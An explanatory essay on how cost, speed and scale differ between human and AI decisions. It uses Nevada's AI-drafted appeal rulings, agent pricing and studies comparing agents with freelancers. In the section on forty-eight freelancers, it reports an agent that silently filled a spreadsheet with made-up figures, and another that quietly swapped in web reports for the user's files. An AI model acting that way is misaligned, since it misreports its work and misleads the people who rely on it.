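# How cost, speed and scale separate human decisions from AI decisions

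## What are the cost, speed and scale of a decision?

A decision is a choice of one course of action from several. A person making one spends some of their limited time. An artificial intelligence (AI) system uses computation instead, which its operator can buy, speed up and run in many copies at once. Human and AI decisions therefore differ in cost, in speed (how soon a decision comes) and in scale (how many decisions come from the same source). Each can change without the others, although people tend to confuse the three because a cheap machine is often also fast and makes many decisions. A benefits office shows how they can vary separately.

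People in Nevada can appeal the state's decisions on their unemployment benefits. A state employee called a referee holds a hearing, where all sides present evidence and testimony, and then has 30 days to issue a written ruling. Most of the work after the hearing is reviewing the transcript, finding the law that applies and writing the decision letter. In August 2024 state officials approved a contract with Google for software that compares the transcript and documents with state and federal law and drafts a ruling. The referee must check and sign the draft before it takes effect.

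Officials' estimates of the time involved appear in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* from 2024, in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) and in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* from 2026:

| Account | Ruling by hand | AI draft | Referee's check |
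|---|---|---|---|
| The Nevada Independent, 2024 | 3 hours on average | within 5 minutes | no figure |
| Route Fifty, 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| The Nevada Independent, 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

The 2025 figures are somewhat doubtful. Route Fifty described a system already in use, which the state said had made approvals four times faster. But in 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that the agency had been testing the tool on old appeals, that poor accuracy had delayed it, and that its launch was still some weeks away. The estimated time for a referee to check a ruling had also at least doubled. On the 2026 figures, the tool saves no referee time on a ruling that takes ten minutes by hand, because the check alone takes ten minutes. State senator Skip Daly made much the same complaint. The tool still saves at least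 two and a half hours on a three-hour ruling. It does not shorten the hearing, which can take up to five hours.

### Costs that come once and costs that come every time

The marginal cost of a decision is the cost of making one more once everything needed to make it is in place. When a referee rules without AI, the marginal cost is mostly the referee's hours. With AI, it is the computation used to draft the ruling plus the referee's check. A fixed cost occurs once per system, no matter how many rulings follow. If F is the fixed cost, m the marginal cost and n the number of decisions, then the average cost of a decision is F/n + m.

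Nevada's project is priced at $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million by early 2026. Some of that sum may well pay for running the system, but if all of it is fixed cost, the fixed cost per ruling (F/n) is $260 over 10,000 appeals, roughly the number outstanding in 2024. Over 40,000 appeals, the backlog that Route Fifty reported, it is $65. If each ruling takes two and a half fewer hours, the state would pay $104 for every hour of referee time it freed with 10,000 appeals and $26 with 40,000. Whether that is good value depends far more on the number of appeals than on whether a draft takes two minutes or five.

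Referees also require an upfront investment, the years it takes to learn the law. The state's problem was that it had to repeat this investment for each new referee. The agency's chief information officer told Route Fifty that adding staff was not really the answer when the work needs such specialised people.

Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same time or money. When the pandemic closed Nevada's hotels and casinos, weekly unemployment claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000, and a backlog of appeals built up, waiting for the few people qualified to hear them. Spending three hours on one ruling then made someone else wait three more hours. The wage bill doesn't include that delay, since the state pays the same wages for the ruling even when no other claimants are waiting.

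### Fast, cheap and busy

Latency is the time from the start of a decision to its result. Throughput is the number of decisions completed in a given period. Ten referees who each take three hours over a ruling complete ten times as many rulings as one referee does, but each ruling still takes three hours from the moment a referee opens the file. Hiring raises throughput and leaves that latency alone. (The wait before anyone opens the file does get shorter, so it matters where the clock starts. A five-minute draft can sit inside a process that takes months.)

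AI companies charge more for the same model's output when the customer wants it sooner. They price their language models, programs that take in text and produce text, by the token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word. The AI company Anthropic halves its price for customers who can wait up to 24 hours, according to its *Batch processing*, and accepts up to 100,000 requests in one batch. Most batches finish within an hour, but a request that the system has not reached after 24 hours expires. Anthropic also offers faster output at a higher price. Its *Fast mode* describes the same model, with the same abilities, producing tokens up to 2.5 times as fast. For Claude Opus 5.5, one of the company's large models, a million tokens of output cost $10 in a batch and $20 at the standard rate. In fast mode they cost $40, four times the batch price, according to the *Fast mode* guide for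 Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Its competitor OpenAI also charges double for speed on its model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*.

Scale is the number of decisions that one decider or one model actually makes. An overnight batch of 100,000 requests is cheap, slow and large in scale. Nevada's tool was, for a while, fast but small in scale. Officials said it could draft a ruling in a few minutes, long before it was due to draft one that would take effect.

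### How an AI agent acts

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions with software tools. At its centre is a language model. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the process for Codex, OpenAI's software agent, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* gives nearly the same account for Claude. Applied to an imaginary agent that handles benefit appeals from start to finish, it runs like this:

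1. Ordinary software puts together a prompt, which contains standing instructions, a list of available tools and the task. It turns the prompt into tokens, each of them a number that stands for an entry in the model's vocabulary.
2. The model produces new tokens one after another. Together they form either a final message or a tool call, a structured request such as a search of the state code for rules on resignation.
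3. Other software runs the search. The model itself never runs anything.
4. The software adds the search result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model's output contains no further tool call.

An action is a step that changes something outside the decider, such as sending a message, making a payment or altering a file. The search in this example is not an action because it changes nothing, whereas a tool call that stops a claimant's payments is. The loop handles both the same way. The agent's builders determine whether it can stop a payment by choosing which tools to put on the list and what permission to require.

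Every tool call adds at least one round trip to the latency, and Anthropic warns that for a small task these trips can take longer than the work itself. Tool calls also lengthen the prompt. If each step adds k tokens and the software sends the whole prompt every time, n steps send k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. According to Bolin, a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A hundred steps of 1,000 tokens each make a conversation of 100,000 tokens, but the software sends about five million tokens along the way. If the old prompt stands unchanged at the beginning of the new one, the software can reuse earlier computation, and the computation needed to run the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. Changing the list of tools partway through can prevent this reuse.

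### Running many copies

A state that needs a second referee has to find and train one, whereas an operator can run a second copy of a model by starting another request. The copies share the model's parameters, which are the numbers fixed by training, but each has its own prompt.

The research institute Epoch AI worked out what this looks like on the hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes Kimi K2.6, a freely available model with a trillion parameters, and a rack of 72 connected chips from the manufacturer Nvidia. To produce a token, the chips must read the parameters from memory, about 500 gigabytes of them, and one reading serves every user on the rack. Suppose each of B users sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The time to serve them all is then roughly

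- 869 + 0.5B milliseconds, for B up to about 870
- 1.5B milliseconds, for B above that.

A single user would have the answer in about 0.87 seconds. With 870 users at once, everyone would have it in about 1.3 seconds, so the rack does 870 times the work in one and a half times the time. Like cost, the time has a fixed part, 869 milliseconds for the batch, and a marginal part, half a millisecond for each extra user. With 1,740 users, everyone waits 2.6 seconds. By then throughput has stopped rising, and adding users only increases latency. These times are much too short because the formula leaves out communication delays and wasted capacity. Epoch AI found that its uncorrected model overshot real experiments fivefold on average. The tradeoff between users and waiting time remains after the correction.

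Copies also let one person have several agents at work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that, among daily Codex users at OpenAI, those at the 99th percentile regularly had agents do more than 60 hours of work in a day. To fit that into 24 hours, at least three agents must have been running at once for part of the day. These are the heaviest users at the company that makes Codex, so they are not typical.

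Estimates for a whole company are much larger and much less certain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* started from an estimate that OpenAI's model GPT-5 handled about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours would get through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's daily total would equal the output of 80 million workers. But on software tasks that the research group METR had timed people doing, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Much of the disagreement is about how many model tokens equal an hour of human work, which remains unsettled. Epoch AI calls the figure speculative and restricts it to tasks that AI systems can already do.

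### The share of a working life

*80,000 Hours*, Todd's career guide, counts a career as 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years, or 80,000 hours in all. A one-hour decision therefore takes 1/80,000 of a career. A referee who spent every hour of a career writing rulings, at three hours each, would finish fewer than 27,000. The backlog of 40,000 appeals would take 120,000 hours, or one and a half careers.

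Short decisions add up in the same way. A million decisions at ten minutes each take about 166,700 hours, a little over two working lives. An institution could divide them among a hundred people and finish in about ten months, but the total hours would stay the same. The shortest check in Nevada's 2026 estimate also takes ten minutes, so having a referee check each of a million AI drafts would take at least two working lives.

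Counting the decider's hours is a crude measure. It treats all hours as alike and leaves out the time of everyone else, such as the claimant and witnesses who also sat through the hearing. Still, it records a loss that a wage does not, because the referee cannot get the three hours back even if the state finds more money in next year's budget.

### What is scarce for an AI system

An AI system has no counterpart to the 80,000 hours. Its operator can run the same model again tomorrow, and a million rulings leave the model no closer to the end of a career. Its decisions have a price, but they use up no lifetime of its own, in the sense of a fixed stock of hours that every decision reduces. (Whether a machine experiences anything is a separate question, and the arithmetic does not depend on it.)

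However, computing hardware is scarce. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run models of a given size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while rough indicators of demand grow about tenfold. If both trends held, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple each year. Epoch AI stresses how uncertain its demand estimate is, but Anthropic has already cut customers' quotas at peak hours. A chip working on one request can't work on another, so computation has an opportunity cost, just as a referee's afternoon does. The chips also need electricity. Both cost money, but a customer who can pay may still reach a quota at peak hours.

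A model's context window also limits how many tokens it can handle in one run, counting both input and output. Some models of 2026 have a window of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A five-hour hearing at 150 words a minute comes to about 60,000 tokens and fits easily. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may still fill the window, so at a set threshold Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version and continues. Long prompts are expensive well before they reach the limit, because chips produce fewer tokens a second when processing them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips could together produce 20 billion tokens a second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only a fortieth of that, 500 million, for prompts 16 times as long, at 128,000 tokens.

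The remaining limit is the user's patience. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second, about 26 words, as a rough minimum for a service to feel acceptable, which restricts how many users an operator can serve from one rack. The limit exists because a person waiting for an answer is using up part of the 80,000 hours. When nobody is waiting, the operator can run the work overnight, and the customer pays half the price.

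## How much cheaper and faster is AI than human work?

The Nevada estimates cover one kind of document and come from officials with a project to defend. Researchers have also compared people and AI agents directly on a range of office work, and the agents were much faster and cheaper. The size of the gap depends a good deal on how the researchers determined the time people took and how they treated failed work.

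### Forty-eight freelancers and four agents

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave the same 16 tasks to people and to agents. The tasks involved data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included checking attendance data and designing a company's landing page. The researchers hired 48 freelancers with relevant experience through Upwork, three per task, and recorded their screens, mouse clicks and keystrokes. The freelancers could use any software they liked, including AI. The researchers tested four agent setups: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands with each of two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A program scored all the work at a series of checkpoints.

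On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. A job that took a person an hour would take an agent about seven minutes. The freelancers charged $24.79 a task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, which is 96.2% and 90.4% less. The researchers estimated costs only for OpenHands, so these savings may not apply to the two commercial agents. (The paper also describes the agents as 88.3 to 96.6% faster, but 96.6% is the reduction in the number of actions. An agent can enter a whole file in one action and a person can't, so the number of actions is a poor guide to time.)

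The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers', and some of the failures were hard to notice. In one task, the worker had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which is trivial for a person. An agent that could not extract the figures filled the spreadsheet with plausible made-up numbers, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. Saving $22 this way is no use to a client who relies on the spreadsheet. Another agent had trouble reading the company reports the user had supplied, so it used reports it found on the web instead.

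The freelancers also did things nobody had asked for. Two of the three who designed a landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while the agents' pages all worked only on laptops. So even when an agent and a freelancer both passed, the client may not have received equally good work.

Wang and colleagues also report that people who used AI to automate a task worked 17.7% more slowly. The marketing trade publication PPC Land cited this figure in 2026 as independent evidence that automation can slow people down once they count the time spent checking. But the figure comes from about three of the 48 freelancers. Only 24.5% of the freelancers' workflows involved AI. In three quarters of those, the freelancer used AI for particular steps, such as getting ideas for a design, and worked 24.3% faster than people without AI. The slowdown occurred in the remaining quarter,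 where the freelancer handed over the entire task and then had to review and debug the result.

Wang and colleagues add that people who hand over a whole task may know less about it, in which case they might have been slow without AI too. The slowdown is plausible, but its size is close to unknown. The slowdown also doesn't contradict the 88.3% figure, which is for agents working alone with nobody checking the output.

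In another experiment, the researchers split a data analysis job between a person and an agent. Manus had failed at the job because it could not find the right files. Once a person had gathered the files, the agent did the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

### Matched tasks at Perplexity

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, using data from two products of the AI company Perplexity. Search, an assistant, answers questions and cites its sources, but leaves any next steps to the user. Computer, an agent, can also run commands, write files and operate other software. The paper uses 10,000 pairs of nearly identical opening requests, each pair typed by the same user, with one request to each product. The pairs came from 8,357 users between February and May 2026. This matching controls for people's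 tendency to send quick questions to an assistant and big jobs to an agent.

The average task takes an estimated 269 minutes for a person with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, or 87% less time. The estimated cost is 94% lower.

The 269 minutes of human time is an estimate. The researchers assigned each tool call that Computer made in a session the time they assumed a skilled professional would need to do the same thing by hand. A terminal command counted as 5 minutes, a file edit as 10 and a new file as 15. Web searches counted as zero because Search already does them. This method assumes that a person would do the task the same way as the agent. If an agent runs ten short commands to find out what is in a folder, the method adds 50 minutes to the human time, even though a person could open the folder and look.

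Of the 36 minutes, 26 are Computer's measured average running time, and the other 10 are a flat allowance the researchers added for the user to write the request and review the output. They priced human time at the average US wage for the field, such as $58 an hour for programming and $32 for education. Running the model added $4 to $10 a task for Computer and about 5 cents for Search.

Two other methods also showed large time savings. A language model that saw only the text of each request estimated the human time at 227 minutes. In interviews, 25 users described speedups from 5-fold to over 300-fold, with a median of about 25. Neither method measured time directly, and people who keep using an agent are likely to be those it has helped.

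The stress test is more persuasive. The researchers found that their time estimates for each tool call could be seven times too high before Computer lost its time advantage, and 16 times too high before it lost its cost advantage. In his own summary of *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang advises readers to treat the magnitudes as "approximate orders of magnitude". That seems right, since the data support a roughly tenfold cost saving much better than a saving of 94%.

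Perplexity also has an interest in the result. PPC Land pointed out that three of the four authors work there (Yang is at Harvard), that the study had not been peer reviewed, and that it compares only Perplexity's own products. PPC Land was particularly wary of the claim about quality, because the researchers inferred quality from what users typed after each response. Users showed clear dissatisfaction after 1.3% of Computer's responses and 2.9% of Search's. By that measure, the spreadsheet of invented bills would count as good work unless the user noticed the problem.

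The 36 minutes also overstate the user's working time, because the user can do something else during the 26 minutes while Computer runs, as several of the people interviewed did. The user's own time would fall from 269 minutes to 10, a saving of 96%, but this estimate depends heavily on the 10 minutes, which are an assumption.

### How long a task must be before an agent pays

A user who delegates a job has to describe all of it in advance and check the result at the end. Yang and colleagues treat this as a fixed cost, to which each step of the task adds a marginal cost. For a task of n steps, the total costs are

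- with the assistant: f₁ + m₁n
- with the agent: f₂ + m₂n

where f is the fixed cost and m the marginal cost per step. The agent has the higher fixed cost and the lower marginal cost. Setting the two totals equal and solving for n gives the break-even length:

n* = (f₂ − f₁) / (m₁ − m₂)

The assistant is cheaper for tasks with fewer steps than the break-even length, n*, and the agent is cheaper for longer ones. In the paper's example, which uses made-up costs, the assistant has a fixed cost of 1 plus 17 per step, and the agent has a fixed cost of 18 plus 1 per step. The break-even length is 17/16, or about 1.06 steps, so a one-step task should go to the assistant and a two-step task to the agent.

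The Perplexity data give a less extreme answer. Counting each tool call as a step, Yang and colleagues estimate 2.66 minutes a step with Search and 0.46 with Computer. If the 10 minutes of oversight make up the whole difference in fixed cost, then

n* = 10 / (2.66 − 0.46) ≈ 4.5 steps.

In money the gap is $1.89 a step ($2.05 against $0.16). Ten minutes of a $46-an-hour analyst's time costs $7.67, so the agent pays for itself after about four steps. (The 0.46 minutes may be too high. At 2.66 minutes a step, 269 minutes is about 101 steps, and 26 minutes spread over 101 steps is only 0.26 minutes each. Using 0.26 lowers the break-even length from 4.5 steps to 4.2, which hardly matters.)

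The time spent checking does matter. The median user typed 652 characters in a session with Computer and 448 with Search, and the extra 204 characters take a minute or so to type. The rest of the fixed time is review. Ten minutes may be enough for a travel itinerary. If a lawyer needs an hour to check a contract, the break-even length rises to about 27 steps. If checking takes four hours, it rises to 109 steps, slightly more than the average task has. This is consistent with the researchers' own stress test, in which the average time advantage disappeared once they multiplied the oversight time by 24, to four hours.

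### What an AI charges for an hour of human work

Another way to compare costs is to look at the hardest tasks a model can do. METR, the research group that times people on software tasks, rates models by their 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model would complete with 50% probability. A model with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours for a task that takes an expert two hours.

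In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord defines a model's "hourly" cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours the task takes a person. If a model costs $30 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $15, however long the model runs.

Ord took his figures from a METR chart that plots the length of task each model can manage against how much is spent. Human engineers cost at best $120 an hour, and an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. For a model, spending more on tokens beyond a certain point hardly lengthens the tasks it can do, so its hourly cost climbs steeply near its limit.

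| | Hourly cost on easier tasks | Hourly cost near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

At $350 an hour, OpenAI's o3 would cost $525 for a task that an engineer would do for $180, and it would fail half the time.

Ord doubted the figures at that end of the range. He was puzzled that OpenAI's models cost so much more than those of Anthropic and xAI, and the OpenAI prices on METR's page still seemed to be estimates based on an older model, o1. The real costs could be several times lower. If they were five times lower, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its limit, less than the engineer. The chart also covered only a few models, and some of the curves jumped at the end because the models gave no answer until the last moment.

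Ord nevertheless saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising as horizons lengthened. If so, the longest tasks AI can do will be too expensive to be worth giving to it, at least at first. Several people disagreed. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that spending can rise because models take on bigger jobs, which would cost more whoever did them. Suppose one model does a task that takes a human one hour for $5, and its successor does a ten-hour task for $50. Spending per task has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs $5 for each hour of human work it replaces. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though its charts used invented data to illustrate the point.

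The LessWrong post *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…* uses METR's data to test Ord's claim that AI's hourly costs are rising. The ratio of AI cost to human cost at the 50% horizon has not risen from one leading model to the next. Horizons also kept doubling about every three months when the analysis capped AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost, or $3.75 an hour if an engineer costs $120. The ratio leaves out money spent on failures because it includes only the runs in which a model solved the task. Even so, this is better evidence than a reading of one chart with uncertain prices, and it counts against Ord's claim, though his measure is still useful. In a later *Scaling Sequence discussion thread*, Ord said that METR's horizons might keep growing partly because of higher spending, and that he expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027 rather than in 2026.

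The models on Ord's chart are all from 2025 or earlier. For 2026, METR has a different measure, the expenditure horizon, which is how much someone can spend on an agent before human labour becomes the better buy. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes the first results. Six models worked on a speedrun, a contest to make a computation finish sooner, and each could spend up to $10,000 a run. People had needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% of speedup, which METR priced at about $2,500. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0, meaning an engineer was the better buy from the first dollar, to $3,300.

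METR calls the human figure very uncertain. The test was also hard because the models started from record number 78, after contestants had already found the easier improvements. It still suggests that agents' low prices help least on work where each further gain is difficult, even with 2026 models.

### Cheap tokens and cheap tasks

Ord's figures describe the best models when they were new. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability then falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. If a job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

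Token prices are a poor guide to how the cost of AI work is changing. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to do this. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but the total cost fell only about threefold because each token was nearly three times as expensive. Conversely, a model whose tokens cost a quarter as much is more expensive to use if it needs five times as many.

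A threefold fall in cost over eight months is about a fivefold fall over a year, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Costs fall because chips improve, developers train models to reason more briefly, and they train small models to imitate the output of large ones, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so costs may fall more slowly for ordinary work. There may also be a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however its developers train it.

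### The cost of failures and checks

A price per attempt leaves out whatever it costs to discover that an attempt failed and put it right. Wang and colleagues' prices show how much this can matter. Suppose a client first gives a task to OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 for $2.39, pays someone to check the result, and hires a freelancer for $24.79 if the result is wrong. If p is the probability that the agent succeeds and v is the cost of the check, the client pays on average

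2.39 + v + (1 − p) × 24.79.

The success rates and checking costs below are invented for the example.

| Agent succeeds | Cost of check | Average cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | none | $2.39 | 90% |
| 90% of the time | $5 | $9.87 | 60% |
| 50% of the time | $5 | $19.79 | 20% |
| 50% of the time | $10 | $24.79 | none |

The agent costs $2.39 in every row. In the last row, making it free would save the client less than a tenth of the bill. The example assumes that the check catches every error. If it doesn't, the client also bears the cost of acting on bad work, which for a legal filing or a set of accounts could far exceed $24.79.

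The client could also run the agent again after a failure. At a 50% success rate, a correct result takes two attempts on average and would cost $14.78 with $5 checks, if one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Repeated attempts become expensive on longer tasks. *Agent economics*, a rough model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes reliability by a half-life, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. An agent with a half-life of five hours would complete a quarter of ten-hour tasks and a sixteenth of twenty-hour tasks, so a twenty-hour task would take about 16 attempts. In the post's main case, such an agent stops being cheaper than a person on tasks of around 12 to 16 hours. Making each step 25 times cheaper improved the agent's cost relative to a person's about ninefold, while lengthening the half-life from one hour to five improved it 90-fold. These numbers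 depend on the post's assumptions, but on long tasks a more reliable agent is likely to save more money than a cheaper one.

### Words per minute and bits per second

Epoch AI's rough minimum speed for a tolerable wait is 35 tokens a second, or nearly 1,600 words a minute. A very fast typist manages 120 words a minute, and an adult reads about 240. Even at that minimum speed, an AI service writes about 13 times as fast as the typist and six or seven times as fast as an adult reads.

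*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The paper gives figures of the same order for activities as different as memory contests, solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded and typing. A typist working at 120 words a minute types about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. By the same count, the AI service produces about 130 bits a second.

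The main objection to the figure of 10 bits per second is that it leaves out most of what a brain does. While choosing letters, the typist also controls the force and timing of ten fingers, sits upright and watches the screen. Including all of that would give a much higher number. Zheng and Meister measure only the information that matters to the task, which is reasonable, but their result therefore depends on how they define the task.

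Bits are also an odd unit for decisions, because the information in an answer is unrelated to the work needed to get it right. If an appeal is equally likely to succeed or fail, a referee's verdict conveys one bit whether the referee works on it for three hours or tosses a coin.

Agents' speed advantage over people is smaller on whole tasks than their writing speed suggests. Wang and colleagues' agents took 88.3% less time than the freelancers, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. Computer is about 7.5 times as fast as a person with Search, including the assumed ten minutes of oversight. METR describes agents as "typically several times faster than humans", depending on the model, the task and the setup. The advantage is smaller partly because agents spend much of their time on things other than writing an answer. Given the same opening requests, Search took 33 seconds of computing time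 per session and Computer took 26 minutes, because Computer also had to run programs, use websites and sometimes stop to ask the user for permission.

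## How does the cost of time shape human decisions?

A person who works more slowly than a machine can't get a faster brain or run a second copy of the one they have, so they have to ration its use. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that this explains much of what is distinctive about human thought. Griffiths names three limits: people have limited time, each person has a single brain with a fixed capacity for computation, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. These limits make each other worse, because someone who is short of time can't compensate by computing faster or easily borrow another person's computing power.

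### Tigers, cubes and Go

Limited time means learning from limited data. An early human who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have lived to see them. Even someone who did nothing but learn would have less than a million hours of experience, because a million hours is 114 years, including sleep. Griffiths contrasts this with OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that learned from over 400 billion tokens of text. He calculates that speaking that many words at 150 a minute would take more than 5,000 years. (This counts each token as a whole word. At three quarters of a word per token it would take about 3,800 years, which is still nearly 50 lifetimes.)

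People can learn from so little data because they already favor some conclusions over others. In machine learning, anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes is called inductive bias. A child who sees one tiger and hears the word for it could take the word to mean that kind of animal or anything orange and black, since the tiger fits both meanings equally well. The child picks the animal because of a bias they already had. A company training a model can often do better by collecting more data than by designing a good bias, but a child can't collect data on that scale. Griffiths suggests that evolution did for people roughly what training on a huge dataset does for a model.

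In his account, people break problems into parts because their computation is limited. A Rubik's cube can always be solved in 20 moves or fewer. Computers have found the shortest solution from every position, but these solutions follow little pattern, so storing them takes an enormous lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They use a method that fits in a short booklet, memorising between a few dozen and a few hundred set sequences and working towards subgoals, such as completing one side first.

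A system with enough computation does not need subgoals, because it can plan all the way to the end. Experts at the board game Go have found some of AI systems' moves alien because they could not work out what the moves were for. Griffiths thinks we should expect this. The system selects a move because it is likely to bring a small advantage many moves later, and there may be no nearer aim for an expert to discover.

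People need teaching, writing and institutions because their communication is limited. A Go player can study the games and commentary of earlier generations, who together played more than one person could in a lifetime. Companies let people specialise, so each person sees more examples of one kind of problem, and scientific journals carry results to readers who never meet the author. These methods are all slower than copying, so Nevada can't quickly add referees.

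This is a theory about where human abilities come from, and Griffiths did not test it experimentally. He also points out that the same limits apply to other animals. Gazelles have short lives and one brain each but did not develop science, so the limits can't be the whole explanation. The theory is still useful because it predicts that machines should resemble people when they face the same limits. One of Griffiths's examples is software that has to learn a new user's habits before the user gives up on it.

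### When there is less time left to benefit

Anyone who will face the same kind of choice again has to decide whether to use the method they know or try one that might be better. Researchers call this the tradeoff between exploiting and exploring. Exploring is worth more when a person has more chances left to use what they learn, so Griffiths expects people to explore less as they get older. He cites a proposal that childhood is a period for exploration.

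For example, a Nevada referee might consider spending 20 hours learning a new way to search the state code, with a one in four chance that it would save six minutes on every later ruling. The expected saving is 1.5 minutes a ruling, so the referee would need to write 800 more rulings to recover the 20 hours. At three hours a ruling, that is about 14 months of work. A referee with ten years left in the job would expect to save about 167 hours. A referee with the same information and the same chance of success who retires in six months would expect to save only about eight hours, and should stick to the old method.

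Factors other than age can also shorten the time a new method will be used. If the state plans to replace its legal database in a year, even the younger referee can use the method in only about 670 rulings, too few to justify the 20 hours. An institution can also lengthen that time. If the retiring referee can teach the method to five colleagues who have ten years left, their rulings count too, and the 20 hours are probably worthwhile. But almost all the benefit then goes to other people, so the office may have to give the referee the time.

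### How long to think

The traditional standard of rationality in economics is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. This means listing every possible outcome of each action, multiplying each outcome's value by its probability, and adding up the results. The standard doesn't account for the time this takes, which could be hours even for a choice as minor as which toothpaste to buy.

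The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a rational strategy has to suit both the world and the limits of the mind using it. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes his best-known suggestion, satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Someone who sells their house to the first buyer to offer $300,000 is satisficing. They may miss a better offer next month, but they save a month of showing people round.

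Satisficing doesn't determine whether the seller should hold out for $300,000 or $320,000. Simon's general idea, that people are rational within limits, is called bounded rationality, and Lieder and Griffiths argue that researchers have often used the term so loosely that it fits many different ways of thinking. For a more precise standard, they turn to AI researchers, who had already defined a program as bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would perform better. Lieder and Griffiths apply this standard to people and call it resource rationality. A resource-rational person makes the best possible use of their limited time and brain, so they keep thinking only while the expected gain from more thought exceeds its cost.

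In a talk, *Humans* (2019), Griffiths uses this idea to explain a familiar mistake. People overestimate the chance of dramatic events such as shark attacks and plane crashes. Perhaps they judge a risk by imagining a few possible outcomes. If they imagined each outcome as often as it really happens, a handful of tries could easily miss a rare disaster. Griffiths's example is Russian roulette with one bullet and six chambers. He says a person would have to imagine about 51 rounds to be 99.9% sure of deciding not to play. (The chance of imagining n rounds without a bullet is (5/6)^n, so 38 rounds are enough for 99.9%, and 51 would give 99.99%.)

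Either number is far too many. A better method is to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how good or bad they are. This makes estimates from a few samples vary as little as possible, and the bullet comes to mind almost immediately. People who think this way make safe decisions quickly, but they overestimate how often extreme events, such as shark attacks, happen.

Someone could excuse almost any mistake by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much thought. The explanation is of little use unless someone can say in advance how much thought avoiding the mistake would take. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked Griffiths about people who eat too much sugar and fat although they know it is bad for them, Griffiths replied that he was not trying to explain all poor choices this way.

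### The cost of one more minute

A simple model shows how the price of time affects the quality of a decision. A person must choose between two options, one of them right. If they don't think at all, their chance of error is 50%. After t minutes of thought, it is

0.5e^(−t/k)

where k measures how hard the problem is. Every k minutes of thought remove 63% of the remaining chance of error. If a mistake costs V dollars and a minute of thinking costs c dollars, the expected total cost is

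0.5Ve^(−t/k) + ct.

Another minute reduces the chance of error by roughly 1/k of its current value. The minute therefore saves about V/k times the current chance of error, and it is worth spending if this is more than c. The person should stop when

chance of error = ck/V,

which happens after k × ln(V/(2ck)) minutes. For a $100 mistake and k = 10 minutes, the results are:

| Cost of a minute | Time spent thinking | Chance of error | Expected total cost |
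|---|---|---|---|
| $5 or more | none | 50% | $50 |
| $1 | 16 minutes | 10% | $26.09 |
| $0.10 | 39 minutes | 1% | $4.91 |
| $0.01 | 62 minutes | 0.1% | $0.72 |

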